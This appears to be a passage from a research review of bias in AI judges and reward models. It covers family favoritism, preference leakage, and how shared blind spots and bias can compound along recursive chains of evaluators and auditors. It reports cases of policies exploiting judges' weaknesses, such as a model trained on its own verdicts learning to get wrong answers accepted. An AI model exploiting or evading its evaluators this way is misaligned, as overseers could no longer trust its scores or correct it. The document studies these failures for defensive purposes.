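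The table gives the correlation between each reward model's scores and the style scores for four of the ten language models. A positive number means the reward model gave higher scores to text that suited that language model.

| Reward model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Skywork, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
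| Skywork, based on Qwen3 8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Skywork, based on Qwen3 0.6B | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| OpenAssistant, based on DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Reward models clearly respond to style, but they do not consistently favor the style of their own base model. All five favored Qwen 2.5 7B's style most, including the two based on Llama. The reward model based on Qwen3 8B favored Qwen3 8B's style no more than the Llama-based ones did, and the one based on Qwen3 0.6B slightly penalized its own base model's style. The Llama-based reward models favored Llama 3.1's style, but the one based on Qwen3 8B favored it about as strongly.

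Inherited weights can't explain why the DeBERTa reward model favored Qwen's style, because DeBERTa is an older Microsoft model with no connection to Qwen. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models may learn to reward the styles of the models that wrote or labeled their preference data. Or text suited to Qwen 2.5 7B may simply be better. Subtracting the median removes what makes text predictable to all the models, but it does not hold quality fixed. The paper describes the rewards as contaminated by style, but a correlation can't establish that.

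The effects are also small. The average correlation, ignoring sign, was about 0.1 for each reward model, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in how the answers ranked. The largest correlation, 0.37, corresponds to about 14%.

These results are somewhat at odds with the preference that Malik and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Malik and colleagues grouped answers by who wrote them, whereas Fein and colleagues measured how predictable each text was to a model, regardless of who wrote it. A reward model could favor its base model's answers for their content or values without favoring all text that is predictable to its base model. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a reward model simply scores text by how predictable it is to its base model.

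### Training text

Preference leakage occurs because student models pick up their teacher's habits from its text. Li and colleagues also tested whether those habits survive a second round of imitation. As in the main experiment, they trained one Mistral-7B student on text from GPT-4o and another on text from Gemini 1.5. They then had each student write a set of answers and trained a new copy of Mistral-7B on each set. GPT-4o and Gemini judged these new students, which had not trained on text from either judge.

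In one version, the first students answered the instructions they had trained on. In the other, they answered different instructions from UltraFeedback. The table shows the preference leakage scores.

| Students | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directly on the judges' answers | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Second generation, same instructions | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
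| Second generation, different instructions | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |

Most of the leakage persisted in the second generation, but the scores don't establish whether it shrank or grew. The averages fell slightly, entirely because of Arena-Hard, where the published scores depend on how many comparisons end in ties. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has no ties, both second-generation scores are higher than the direct one. Rewording the judges' instructions had also changed the direct Arena-Hard score by ten points.

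The version with different instructions also makes memorization an unlikely explanation, because a student that had only stored GPT-4o's answers would have none to repeat for new instructions. The students must have learned general habits and applied them to new questions.

This makes leakage harder to trace. All the training data for the second-generation students came from a Mistral model, so a developer who recorded only the immediate teacher would find no connection to GPT-4o. GPT-4o would then pass a check for related judges, even though the score is about as high as for its direct students.

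The experiment can't show whether the habits passed through the training text alone or also depended on shared starting weights, because the first and second students both started from the same pretrained Mistral-7B. A student may copy a model with the same starting weights more faithfully than it would copy an unrelated model. Putting a Llama or Qwen model between GPT-4o and the final Mistral student would test whether the habits survive when the models differ. The results also come from a single pair of judges, whose disagreement could partly reflect general differences in their preferences rather than favoritism.

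### A judge's labels

A small judge trained to reproduce a stronger model's grades also learns that model's mistakes. One result is that the small judge comes to favor the stronger model's own answers, a tendency that *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* calls teacher preference bias.

This can happen even if the two models belong to different families. If GPT-4 overrates its own answers and a Mistral model is trained on GPT-4's verdicts, the training will reward the Mistral model for preferring GPT-4's answers. Someone who chose the Mistral model as an independent judge could then get verdicts biased toward GPT-4.

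A small bias in the labels can become a larger one in the new judge's choices. Suppose a teacher grades pairs in which its own answer and a rival's are equally good, and it picks its own 60% of the time. If the new judge is a reward model that can tell the two writers apart by some feature, such as layout, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the teacher's answers a lead of

ln(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.41 points.

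If a developer then uses the reward model to pick the higher-scoring answer, it will choose the teacher's answer in every one of these pairs, even though the scores correspond to only a 60% preference. A lead of 0.41 points changes little when one answer is clearly better, so it mostly affects close contests. Collecting more verdicts from the same teacher would not help, because they would all be biased in the same direction.

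Teachers often explain their verdicts, and the small judge trains on these explanations as well as the labels. The paper treats bias in the labels and bias in the explanations as separate problems. The explanations are also samples of the teacher's writing, so they could make the teacher's style more familiar to the small judge. The judge may therefore pick up the teacher's preferences through both the verdicts and the prose.

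Such labels are common in open training data. The Tulu preference data that Malik and colleagues used contain about 270,000 comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the better answer. A Qwen-based reward model trained on them belongs to the Qwen family by its weights, but it learned which answers to prefer from GPT-4o's choices. The study did not check whether these reward models favor GPT-4o's own answers, which would be a direct test for teacher preference bias.

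In Li and colleagues' experiments, students trained on a judge's verdicts showed much less leakage than students trained on its text. This doesn't contradict teacher preference bias, because a new judge learns to reproduce the verdicts themselves, while a student learns only what they imply about how to write.

### A judge's rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model trained on a judge's scores is called the policy. It may never receive text written by the judge, and in that case the judge can influence it only through the scores. Over many rounds, however, the policy can produce many kinds of answers and learn which ones the judge rewards.

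A made-up example shows how this could look and why it would be hard to interpret. Suppose one policy trains on rewards from GPT-4o and another on rewards from DeepSeek, a model from a Chinese developer. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, gives each policy an average score of 70 out of 100. GLM, a model from another Chinese developer, gives the GPT-trained policy 60 and the DeepSeek-trained policy 68.

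If GLM were simply stricter, both scores should fall by similar amounts, but the GPT-trained policy loses 10 points and the other loses only 2. Family favoritism would produce this pattern if GPT-4o's rewards trained the policy to write text that GPT models score highly, and GPT-4o-mini then gave that text higher scores.

The same scores could also arise without shared taste. The GPT-trained policy may have found weaknesses in GPT-4o's grading, such as a tendency to accept confident but unsupported claims. If GPT-4o-mini has the same weaknesses because it is a small model, any weak judge would have overrated the policy, whatever its family, and any strong one would have scored it lower. If it has them because GPT models make the same errors, those shared errors are a form of kinship, though not one of taste.

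GLM could also be the biased judge. It may favor habits that the other policy learned from DeepSeek's rewards, perhaps because GLM and DeepSeek learned from similar data. The scores alone couldn't show which judge is biased, but human grades of the same answers would help. Adding both a small judge from an unrelated family and a strong judge from OpenAI would also help, by separating the effect of a judge's ability from that of its family.

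### Why a related reward model may train better

Malik and colleagues found that a related reward model can be an advantage in training, even though related judges are a problem in grading. They trained a Tulu 3 policy with 17 reward models and measured the results on nine standard tests. The policy's average score before training was 54.1.

Nine of the reward models also started from a Tulu model, learned from prompts like those used in the policy's training, and were at least moderately accurate. They raised the policy's score to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three others started from Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4, although they scored higher than all nine on the paper's test of reward models.

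When the policy wrote 16 answers to each question and a reward model picked one, with no training involved, the Llama-based reward models chose better answers than the Tulu-based ones. Their disadvantage appeared only when the policy was trained on their scores, so they weren't simply worse judges.

Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to a model's style could be part of the reason. But a reward model that only favored the policy's style would probably not improve the policy's scores on standard tests. Alternatively, a reward model with the same origin as the policy may be more reliable than an unrelated one as the policy's writing changes, and harder to exploit. The experiment does not test either idea. All three mismatched reward models also came from the same Llama model, so the problem might be specific to that model.

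Bad labels could still hurt the policy when it shared weights with the reward model. For comparison, the team trained some Tulu-based reward models on reversed preferences. The worst of them lowered the policy's average score to 38.0, far below where it had started.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. Following this advice produces a better policy on these tests, but the reward model probably also favors that policy's answers slightly. A lineage is narrower than a model family, since Tulu 3 and Meta's chat model both descend from the pretrained Llama 3.1 but count as separate lineages.

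### Hidden traits

The preferences discussed so far leave marks that a reader could in principle find, such as a favored layout or a word like "freedom". A judge might also pass on a trait that isn't visible in the training material. If such a trait depended on how a particular set of weights represents it, sharing the exact base model would matter more than belonging to the same family. A larger model from the same family, with different weights, would then be little better at passing on the trait than an unrelated judge.

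A larger judge from the same family could still pass on broader values. The difference that Christian and colleagues measured appeared in Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, so a large Llama judge might well reward answers about freedom when training a policy based on a smaller Llama.

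## What happens when related models fill successive levels of evaluation

No published experiment appears to have varied the judges' family at each level of a recursive chain, so any answer must be inferred from studies of parts of such a chain. The closest study, *Chain-of-Models* by Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), tested chains of two judges, but for biases other than family favoritism. How much harm a related judge can do depends first on what its verdict is used to decide.

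### Three uses of a verdict

Suppose a judge adds a bonus f to the score of every answer from its own family. When it compares a related model's answer with an outsider's, the related answer wins if

its quality + f > the outsider's quality.

The outsider loses whenever its answer is better by less than f. Most experiments on favoritism measured this kind of comparison. Awuni and colleagues, for example, found that a family judge shifts an even contest to roughly 55 to 45. In a chain, such comparisons would matter when a developer uses a judge to choose which of several models should assist at the next level.

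Training usually compares several answers by the same model. If that model is related to the judge, all of its answers get the bonus, and

(quality of A + f) − (quality of B + f) = quality of A − quality of B.

An equal bonus f added to every reward also cancels in the formula that Christian and colleagues used for the optimum of reinforcement learning. The bonus multiplies every numerator by e^(βf), but Z, the divisor that makes the probabilities add up to 1, grows by the same factor. The bonus therefore has no effect on what the model learns, however large it is.

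A judge that favors its own model family may give a larger bonus to answers that are more typical of that family. Suppose answer A has a quality of 0.52 and a bonus of 0.03, while answer B has a quality of 0.50 and a bonus of 0.06. The judge scores B at 0.56 and A at 0.55, so training pushes the model toward the worse answer. The bonuses affect the ranking only through the difference between them, which average favoritism doesn't measure. A judge could therefore strongly favor its family but barely distort training if all the family's answers get similar bonuses, and it could distort training considerably even if its favoritism averages zero.

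Fein and colleagues come closer to measuring this difference. They found small correlations between reward models' scores and writing style, which is mildly reassuring. However, reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers, so it can exploit a preference that has little effect on ordinary text.

In a pass-or-fail check, a related model's answer passes if its quality plus the bonus f reaches a fixed bar. With a bar of 0.70 and a bonus of 0.05, it passes at a quality of 0.65. The harm depends on how much of the model's work falls between 0.65 and 0.70. A model that finds the task easy will rarely produce such work, but one near the limit of its ability may do so often. A recursive chain needs pass-or-fail checks because someone has to decide whether A2 is good enough to help evaluate A3.

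### Flaws that every check misses

A chain with several checks looks safe because a flaw has to get past all of them. In an invented example, three checks each miss 20% of flaws. If the checks are independent, 0.8% of flaws (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all three.

Now suppose all three judges come from one family, and half of each judge's misses are flaws that the whole family overlooks. These flaws make up 10% of the total, and all of them get through. Each judge misses another 10% of the total from the remaining 90%, which is a miss rate of about 11% on those flaws. If these other misses are independent, the share that gets through is

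0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101, or 10.1%.

That is almost thirteen times as many as with independent checks. A fourth independent check would cut the 0.8% to 0.16%, whereas a fourth judge from the same family would cut the 10.1% only to 10.0%. Testing the judges one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each misses 20% of flaws in both cases. Developers would have to give the judges the same items and count how often they fail together, as Goel and colleagues' similarity measure does for pairs of models.

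Shared oversights could also affect what the judges look for. In recursive reward modeling, people split the evaluation of a hard task into smaller parts. Leike and colleagues warn that if the split leaves out some aspect of the task, the agent being trained may handle that aspect arbitrarily. They suggest having one agent propose the split and another point out what is missing. If the two agents are copies of each other, the second may well overlook the same aspect.

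Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes. Two Qwen judges and a Gemma judge examined programs that had failed their tests, and accepted 44.5%, 25.7% and 60.0% of them. If the judges' errors were independent, all three would accept the same wrong program about 6.9% of the time. They did so 16.4% of the time, about 2.4 times as often. Some of this overlap probably comes from flaws that are hard for any judge to spot, rather than from two of the judges being related.

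### Two judges in a row

Wang and colleagues tested whether a second judge corrects more of the first judge's mistakes when it comes from a different model family. The first judge answered multiple-choice questions containing a misleading cue, such as a claim that most people had chosen option B. The second judge then saw the question and the first judge's reasoning and answer, and gave the final verdict.

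The table shows the percentage of correct final answers for each type of cue. The averages are simple means of the four columns.

| Judges | Majority's opinion | Experts' opinion | Irrelevant remark | User's opinion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B alone | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 | 77.6 |
| Qwen 7B, then Qwen 72B | 83.5 | 74.0 | 92.7 | 72.5 | 80.7 |
| Qwen 72B, then GPT-4o | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 | 82.4 |
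| Qwen 72B, then GLM-5 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 | 77.8 |
| Qwen 72B, then MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 90.5 | 82.5 | 76.9 |
| Qwen 72B, then DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 79.0 | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen 72B, then Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 60.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that auditing within a family is not enough, but these results only weakly support this conclusion. The chain of two Qwen models did better on average than four of the five mixed chains. It also started from a smaller model than the others did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of family. Wang and colleagues report no confidence intervals and caution that differences of a few percentage points may be noise.

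A second test fits the conclusion better. Judges chose between two answers after the user had stated a preference for one. The five mixed chains were right 45% to 53% of the time, compared with 40.5% for the Qwen chain.

The results for Kimi are the most relevant to a longer chain of judges. Kimi resisted the cues well on its own, averaging 88.6% on the multiple-choice questions, but its average fell to 60.5% after it read Qwen's reasoning. A shared family can't explain all of its mistakes, since it made far fewer without that reasoning. An error can evidently pass from one judge to an unrelated one through a persuasive explanation.

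### A bias passed from level to level

A judge can also pass on its bias by training the next judge. A simple way to describe this is

b(next) = r × b(now) + s,

where b is the size of the bias, r is the share that the next judge retains, and s is the bias that each level adds. A bias levels off when b(next) equals b(now). Setting both to b gives b = r × b + s, so b = s / (1 − r), provided that r is between 0 and 1.

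The table shows how a bias of 5 points would develop under various values. These values are invented too.

| Share retained (r) | Bias added (s) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | Fades to zero |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 | Levels off at 4 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 8.0 | Levels off at 10 |
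| 1.0 | 2 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 13.0 | Grows by 2 points per level |
| 1.2 | 0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 10.4 | Grows by 20% per level |

A bias can therefore grow along the chain even when each judge loses part of what it inherits, as in the third row. The final size is very sensitive to r when r is close to 1. With s at 2 points, the bias settles at 10 points if r is 0.8, at 20 if r is 0.9, and at 40 if r is 0.95. But when r is 0.95, the bias takes 13 or 14 levels to move halfway to its final value, so in a chain of three or four levels the starting bias and s matter more than the final value.

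The formula probably exaggerates how much bias grows within one family, because it treats inherited and added bias as separate amounts. A reward model based on Llama starts with some of Llama's preferences, so learning the same preferences from a Llama judge may add little. Growth is also limited because a judge can't choose its own family more than 100% of the time.

### Why second-generation students do not give a value for r

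The scores of Li and colleagues' second-generation students seem to provide an estimate of r. Their average preference leakage scores were 0.82 and 0.95 times the score for students trained directly on the judges' answers.

But these ratios describe how well writing habits survive in students, whereas r in the formula describes how much of a judge's bias survives when it trains another judge. Nobody trained a new judge in that experiment. The preference leakage score also doesn't give either judge's bias.

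The ratios are unstable even as estimates for students. They are 0.62 and 0.64 on Arena-Hard but 1.13 and 1.43 on AlpacaEval 2.0.

Similar experiments with image models have also given inconsistent results. In *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026), student models that had acquired a preference wrote captions for about 8,000 new images, and fresh models then trained on those captions. By the paper's criterion, the preference passed to the second generation with Qwen3-VL in both runs at the lower learning rate and in one of the two runs at the higher rate. With LLaVA-1.5, it passed in one run, but not when the researchers repeated that run with new random seeds.

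A single step would not reliably show what happens over a long chain. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a hidden trait through ten generations of models. They trained three copies of a Qwen 2.5 model to prefer owls and had each copy write number sequences. They filtered out any output containing words and trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the rest. That model then wrote the numbers used to train the next one.

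When asked to choose an animal, the three original models named the owl every time. Their first students did so 55.6% of the time, and the tenth generation 21.1% of the time. The untrained Qwen model never named it in 300 attempts. The share retained per step, r, rose from 0.556 in the first step to about 0.86 over the next four and 0.93 over the last five. If r had stayed at 0.556, the rate would have dropped to about 0.3% by the tenth generation.

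The first step was unusual because it switched the training data from text about owls to numbers. Two of the three original models were chosen because most of their output passed the filter, so other chains might lose the trait faster. The values show that r can change along a chain, but none of them can be used for r in a chain of judges, because a liking for owls is not a judge's bias.

Vo and colleagues also found that a model could have the trait without showing it. When they removed the standard system prompt, the short instruction that Qwen gets before each conversation, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted toward that of the original owl-loving models. If judges' biases behave the same way, a test at one level could miss a bias that appears under the conditions used in training.

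### When an auditor shares the judge's bias

Developers could check a chain by having a separate grader, the auditor, measure whether the models are really improving. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate what goes wrong if the auditor shares the judge's bias. They study recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly proposes changes to itself and keeps those that a judge scores highly, but the calculation applies equally to a chain of evaluators.

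The judge's score for a system consists of its true quality, a bias b and random noise. The auditor's score has the same form, but contains only a share λ of the judge's bias:

judge's score = true quality + b + noise

auditor's score = true quality + λ × b + noise.

An auditor whose errors are unrelated to b has a λ of 0, and the same judge used in the same way has a λ of 1. Subtracting the auditor's score for the initial system from its score for the final one gives, on average,

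audited gain = true gain + λ × (b at the end − b at the start).

Suppose a system improves by 2 points while the judge's bias in its favor rises from 1 point to 7. The judge's score for the system then rises by 8 points. An auditor's score rises by 5 points if its λ is 0.5, and by the correct 2 points only if its λ is 0.

If the bias had stayed at 7 points throughout, even the judge's scores would have shown the gain correctly, because the bias would have cancelled out, as an equal bonus does when a judge compares two answers by one model. A constant preference for the family therefore distorts measurements of progress less than a preference that the system learns to exploit.

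Selection tends to increase the bias because it keeps changes that the judge scores highly. The paper's proposition assumes that λ is not negative, that every accepted change raises b by at least δ, and that no change lowers b. Under these conditions, the audit overstates the gain by at least λ × δ × the expected number of accepted changes. If λ is 0.5, δ is 0.2 points and the expected number of accepted changes is 20, the audit overstates the gain by at least 2 points.

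Chen, Zhu and Zheng warn that family alone doesn't determine λ. Judges from different families can share a bias, and the same model may show less of it with different instructions or on a different task. So an auditor from another developer may not provide an independent check, and a related one may still be useful for some tasks. The only way to know is to compare both graders with a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, such as an automatic test, a panel of experts or a set of labeled examples.

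The result also requires that the auditor's remaining errors average out to zero for every system the process might select, and that both graders use comparable scales. An auditor with a strong preference of its own could violate the first condition. The proposition helps determine what an audit must achieve, but it provides no evidence of how large λ is for real judges.

The paper describes a further problem that recursive reward modeling would have by design. When the judge changes between rounds, the scores no longer share a scale. If a new judge gives 75 points to the same answers that its predecessor gave 70, a rise in scores may only mean that the new judge is more generous. Rescoring old answers with the new judge would reveal the change, but it wouldn't show which judge was closer to the truth.

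### Evidence from repeated rounds

Researchers have worried since at least 2024 that bias builds up over rounds. Xu and colleagues found that a model asked to refine its own answers can become more biased toward them. The paper that introduced CREAM, a method for training models on their own verdicts, suggested that accumulated bias in those verdicts explained why the gains sometimes faded after a few rounds. Both studies used models that are now old, and in both, a single model wrote and judged the answers.

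Zhou's 2026 experiment is easier to interpret because every question had a known answer. A small Qwen3 model answered grade-school math problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Over two rounds, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the acceptance rate hardly changed, so training on the judge's verdicts caused the rise.

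The judge compared answers from one model, so a uniform bonus for its own work would have canceled out. The training instead exploited differences in how convincing the wrong answers looked.

Zhou then gave the answers to other judges. The table shows how many of the wrong answers each judge accepted before and after the first round of training.

| Judge | Before | After | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
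| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 25.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 24.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 19.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 8.8 |

The rise was largest for the Qwen judges, as would be expected if the model had learned to exploit weaknesses common to its family. But Gemma had accepted so many wrong answers at the start that its rate could rise by at most 23.6 points, and it rose by about two-thirds of that. As a share of the possible rise, Gemma was affected as much as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge and more than the 14-billion-parameter one. Only Llama was clearly more resistant. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite this experiment as an example of bias shared across families.

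The conditions also made the effect unusually likely to appear. Zhou had the model answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that the judge could accept. With normal reasoning, the gap between the acceptance rate and the true accuracy was 8.6 points instead of 73.5. In a repeat of the experiment with a Gemma model as both writer and judge, only three of five runs showed the effect.

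*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* offers more reassuring evidence. "Idempotent" here means repeating the training changes little. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for people, and then trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's output. An AI judge rated the trait's strength from 1 to 100. The team counted a trait as amplified if it rose at least 15 points above its initial strength in the fourth round or later.

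When each round started from a fresh copy of the original model, traits mostly persisted or faded. In one set of experiments with free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. Small changes in the setup could prevent it. For example, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples but faded almost to nothing when it had learned from 26. Strong amplification tended to ruin the writing, and in one case the answers turned into long strings of lucky emojis.

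Traits did grow reliably under one procedure, in which each round continued from the previous model's weights and the training data always ranked that model's answers above the original model's. Most of the growth disappeared when the team kept these rankings but restarted from the original weights each round.

In the formula, imitation from a fresh start seems to have an r of at most about 1 and an s near zero, so a trait lasts or fades. Continued training on preferences keeps most of the existing trait and adds more in each round. The two results are compatible with Zhou's because ordinary imitation has no judge to favor some answers over others. Whether a related judge makes a bias grow would then depend on whether the judge keeps rewarding the same tendency and whether the next model starts from the last one's weights.

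In recursive reward modeling, a developer might train each agent from a fresh copy of a pretrained model, which should limit the buildup of traits. But Leike and colleagues also consider training all the agents together or letting them share weights, which is closer to the procedure that amplified traits. The preferences Roe and colleagues used were stronger than a real judge's would be, because they always favored the newest model. A judge that favors its family in 55% of even contests would have a much weaker effect.

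Bias may grow even without training if each model reads what the previous ones wrote. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026), four copies of a model took turns dividing probability among three people who differed in age, gender and race, with each copy reading the reasoning of those before it. The probabilities became more unequal along the chain for all eight models tested. In the paper's example, a change from 60, 20 and 20 percent to 70, 20 and 10 percent raises the measure of inequality by half (r = 1.5). Giving the copies different roles or professions did not stop the trend.

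This measure counts every firmer choice as more bias, and it concerns preferences between people rather than between models. Still, this experiment and Kimi's results suggest that a judge's written reasoning can pass a bias to the next judge. In recursive reward modeling, such reasoning would also reach the person who gives the verdict.

### The comparison with a company

Leike and colleagues compare their scheme to companies, where favoritism usually involves a personal interest. A manager may protect a friend, return a favor or hide a mistake that would make the department look bad. The usual safeguards, such as conflict-of-interest rules, remove that interest or penalize people for acting on it.

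A related judge can mislead the level above without any such interest. It may pass a flawed answer because it would have made the same mistake, or because the answer is written in a style it has learned to associate with quality. The closer comparison is with a company whose accountants all learned from the same faulty textbook. Even if they are honest and have no ties to the departments they audit, they will approve the same wrong figures.

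## What reduces the bias, and what each remedy leaves

The simplest remedy is to instruct the judge not to favor its own answers. When Li and colleagues tried this on GPT-4, its bias did not fall. They also tested four other remedies that keep the same judge and change only what it reads, how it reasons or how its verdict counts. Other researchers have replaced the judge, added more judges, or tried to identify which models are related.

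### Correcting the verdict

Li and colleagues' test used pairs of answers that people had already compared, from three public collections. According to the paper's appendix, one answer in each pair came from GPT-4 and the other from a student of GPT models, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. The team then compared two kinds of mistake by the judge:

error bias = share of the student's wins that the judge gave to GPT-4 − share of GPT-4's wins that the judge gave to the student.

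People decide the "wins" here. Suppose they preferred the student's answer in 100 pairs and GPT-4's answer in another 100. If the judge gave 30 of the first set to GPT-4 and 12 of the second set to the student, the error bias is 30 − 12 = 18 points. It would be zero if the judge erred equally in both directions.

| Remedy | What it changes | Error bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 17.8 |
| Warning | The instructions tell the judge not to favor its own answers | 18.3 |
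| Chain of thought | The judge reasons step by step before its verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | Another wording replaces that of the prompts or answers | 18.7 |
| Auto-calibration | One correction applies to every verdict | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | The correction depends on the kind of case | 7.3 |

Both forms of calibration adjust the judge's probabilities after it has read the answers. In an invented example, a judge gives GPT-4's answer a 60% chance of being better than a student model's, which is 0.41 on the log-odds scale. If the judge overrated GPT-4 by 0.50 on earlier examples, subtracting that amount leaves −0.09, or about 48%, so the judge now prefers the student model's answer. Auto-calibration subtracts the same amount in every case, while contextual calibration estimates the amount for each case from similar examples.

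The paper doesn't explain why the single correction made the bias worse. Leakage varied widely by question type in the main experiment, so one correction was unlikely to fit them all, but a poor fit alone should not push the average in the wrong direction.

Contextual calibration requires examples with human labels, because developers can't tell whether a judge favors GPT-4 too much without knowing how often GPT-4 should win. They also have to know which answer came from the judge or a related model, since the correction applies to that answer.

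Calibration can also lower the error bias by reducing one kind of mistake while increasing the other. If the error rates in the example move from 30% and 12% to 25% and 18%, the bias falls from 18 points to 7, but the number of mistakes rises from 42 to 43. A judge that flipped a coin would have an error bias of zero, so a low bias doesn't show that the corrected judge is accurate, and the paper doesn't report its accuracy. The paper also doesn't give the number of pairs, so differences of a point or two between remedies may be noise.

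These results are also weaker evidence about preference leakage than about self-preference. If every pair compared GPT-4 with one of its students, leakage would favor the student and lower the error bias. A general preference for long or polished answers could raise the error bias, and Li and colleagues did not check for this by running an unrelated judge on the same pairs.

Paraphrasing failed even though removing style roughly halved the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini in the rewriting test. These results are compatible because the score measures only disagreement between judges, which rewriting can reduce without bringing either judge closer to people's verdicts.

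### Comparing answers one quality at a time

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried a remedy that needs no human labels. The judge chooses between two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer it picks most often wins. A familiar layout may sway the judge's overall impression, but it should matter less when the judge has to choose the more accurate answer.

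To measure the effect, the team had 20 models answer 100 questions from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good rivals, once in each order. The bias is

share of pairs in which the judge picked its own answer both times − the same share for a designated answer in pairs written by other models.

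Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, at 0.307 (0.741 − 0.434). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, at −0.229.

The subtraction mostly corrects for inconsistency, although Yang and colleagues intend it to remove general preferences for style and length. In a pair written by other models, at most one answer can win both times. If the two answers are equally likely to be the designated one, the baseline is half the rate at which the judge picks the same answer both times, whatever style it prefers. A judge that likes lists and writes lists would therefore still appear to favor itself.

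The remedy reduced the bias of the four most biased models by 31.5% on average. Most of this came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9% to about 0.09, still above the paper's 0.08 threshold for classifying a judge as biased. The bias of the other three (DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma 3 models) must have fallen by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the paper computed its overall figure.

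The paper is also unclear about which procedure the remedy improved on. One part describes a direct choice between two answers, and another describes scoring each answer separately. If the original procedure scored answers separately, the remedy changed the format as well as splitting up the judgment.

Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes raised the bias slightly. Chen and colleagues had found that longer reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers, but that study used questions with correct answers. When two answers are equally good, the judge may have no error to find.

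Yang and colleagues also tested whether each judge could recognize a clearly better answer, using pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Llama 3.2 3B had almost no measurable bias (−0.001), but it picked the better answer only 51% of the time, so a developer who looked only at bias might have chosen a judge that was guessing. The judges' accuracy on these pairs stayed close to its original level after the remedy was applied, which is some evidence that the remedy had not made them less able to recognize good answers.

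### Changing the judge

A developer can also replace the judge or have a second one review its work. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with misleading cues, only one of the five unrelated reviewers, GPT-4o, did better on average than the pair of Qwen models, so choosing a model from a different family is not enough.

The team therefore devised a rule that picks a reviewer for each kind of cue. It gives every candidate the score

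0.2 × distance from the first judge + 0.3 × accuracy alone + 0.5 × accuracy as a reviewer.

The distance measures how differently two models respond to a few probe prompts. The team measured reviewer accuracy on 100 questions per cue with known answers. On another 100 questions per cue, the rule reached 88.4% accuracy, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o reviewed every case and 80.5% with no reviewer. All of the gain over GPT-4o came from the cue in which the user states an opinion, where the rule picked GLM-5 as the reviewer.

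The rule's last term, based on direct testing of reviewers, mattered most. Without it, the rule picked Kimi for every cue, and accuracy fell to 66.0%. Kimi behaved least like the other models and resisted most cues well on its own, but it was the worst reviewer on average. GPT-4o, the best reviewer, behaved about as much like Qwen as a model from Qwen's own family would.

A developer has to know which kind of cue is present to use the rule, and family favoritism was not among the cues. To apply the approach to favoritism, a developer would need to test each candidate judge on answers of known quality from related and unrelated models.

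Such tests would have to cover specific versions of a model. Yang and colleagues found a self-preference of 0.024 in DeepSeek-V3-0324 but 0.226 in DeepSeek-V3.2, although both were equally good at recognizing clearly better answers. A judge that passes may therefore need to be retested after its next update.

### Using several judges

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed using a panel of smaller judges from different model families instead of one large judge. Across six datasets, the panel outperformed a single large judge, showed less bias toward its members' own models and cost less than one-seventh as much.

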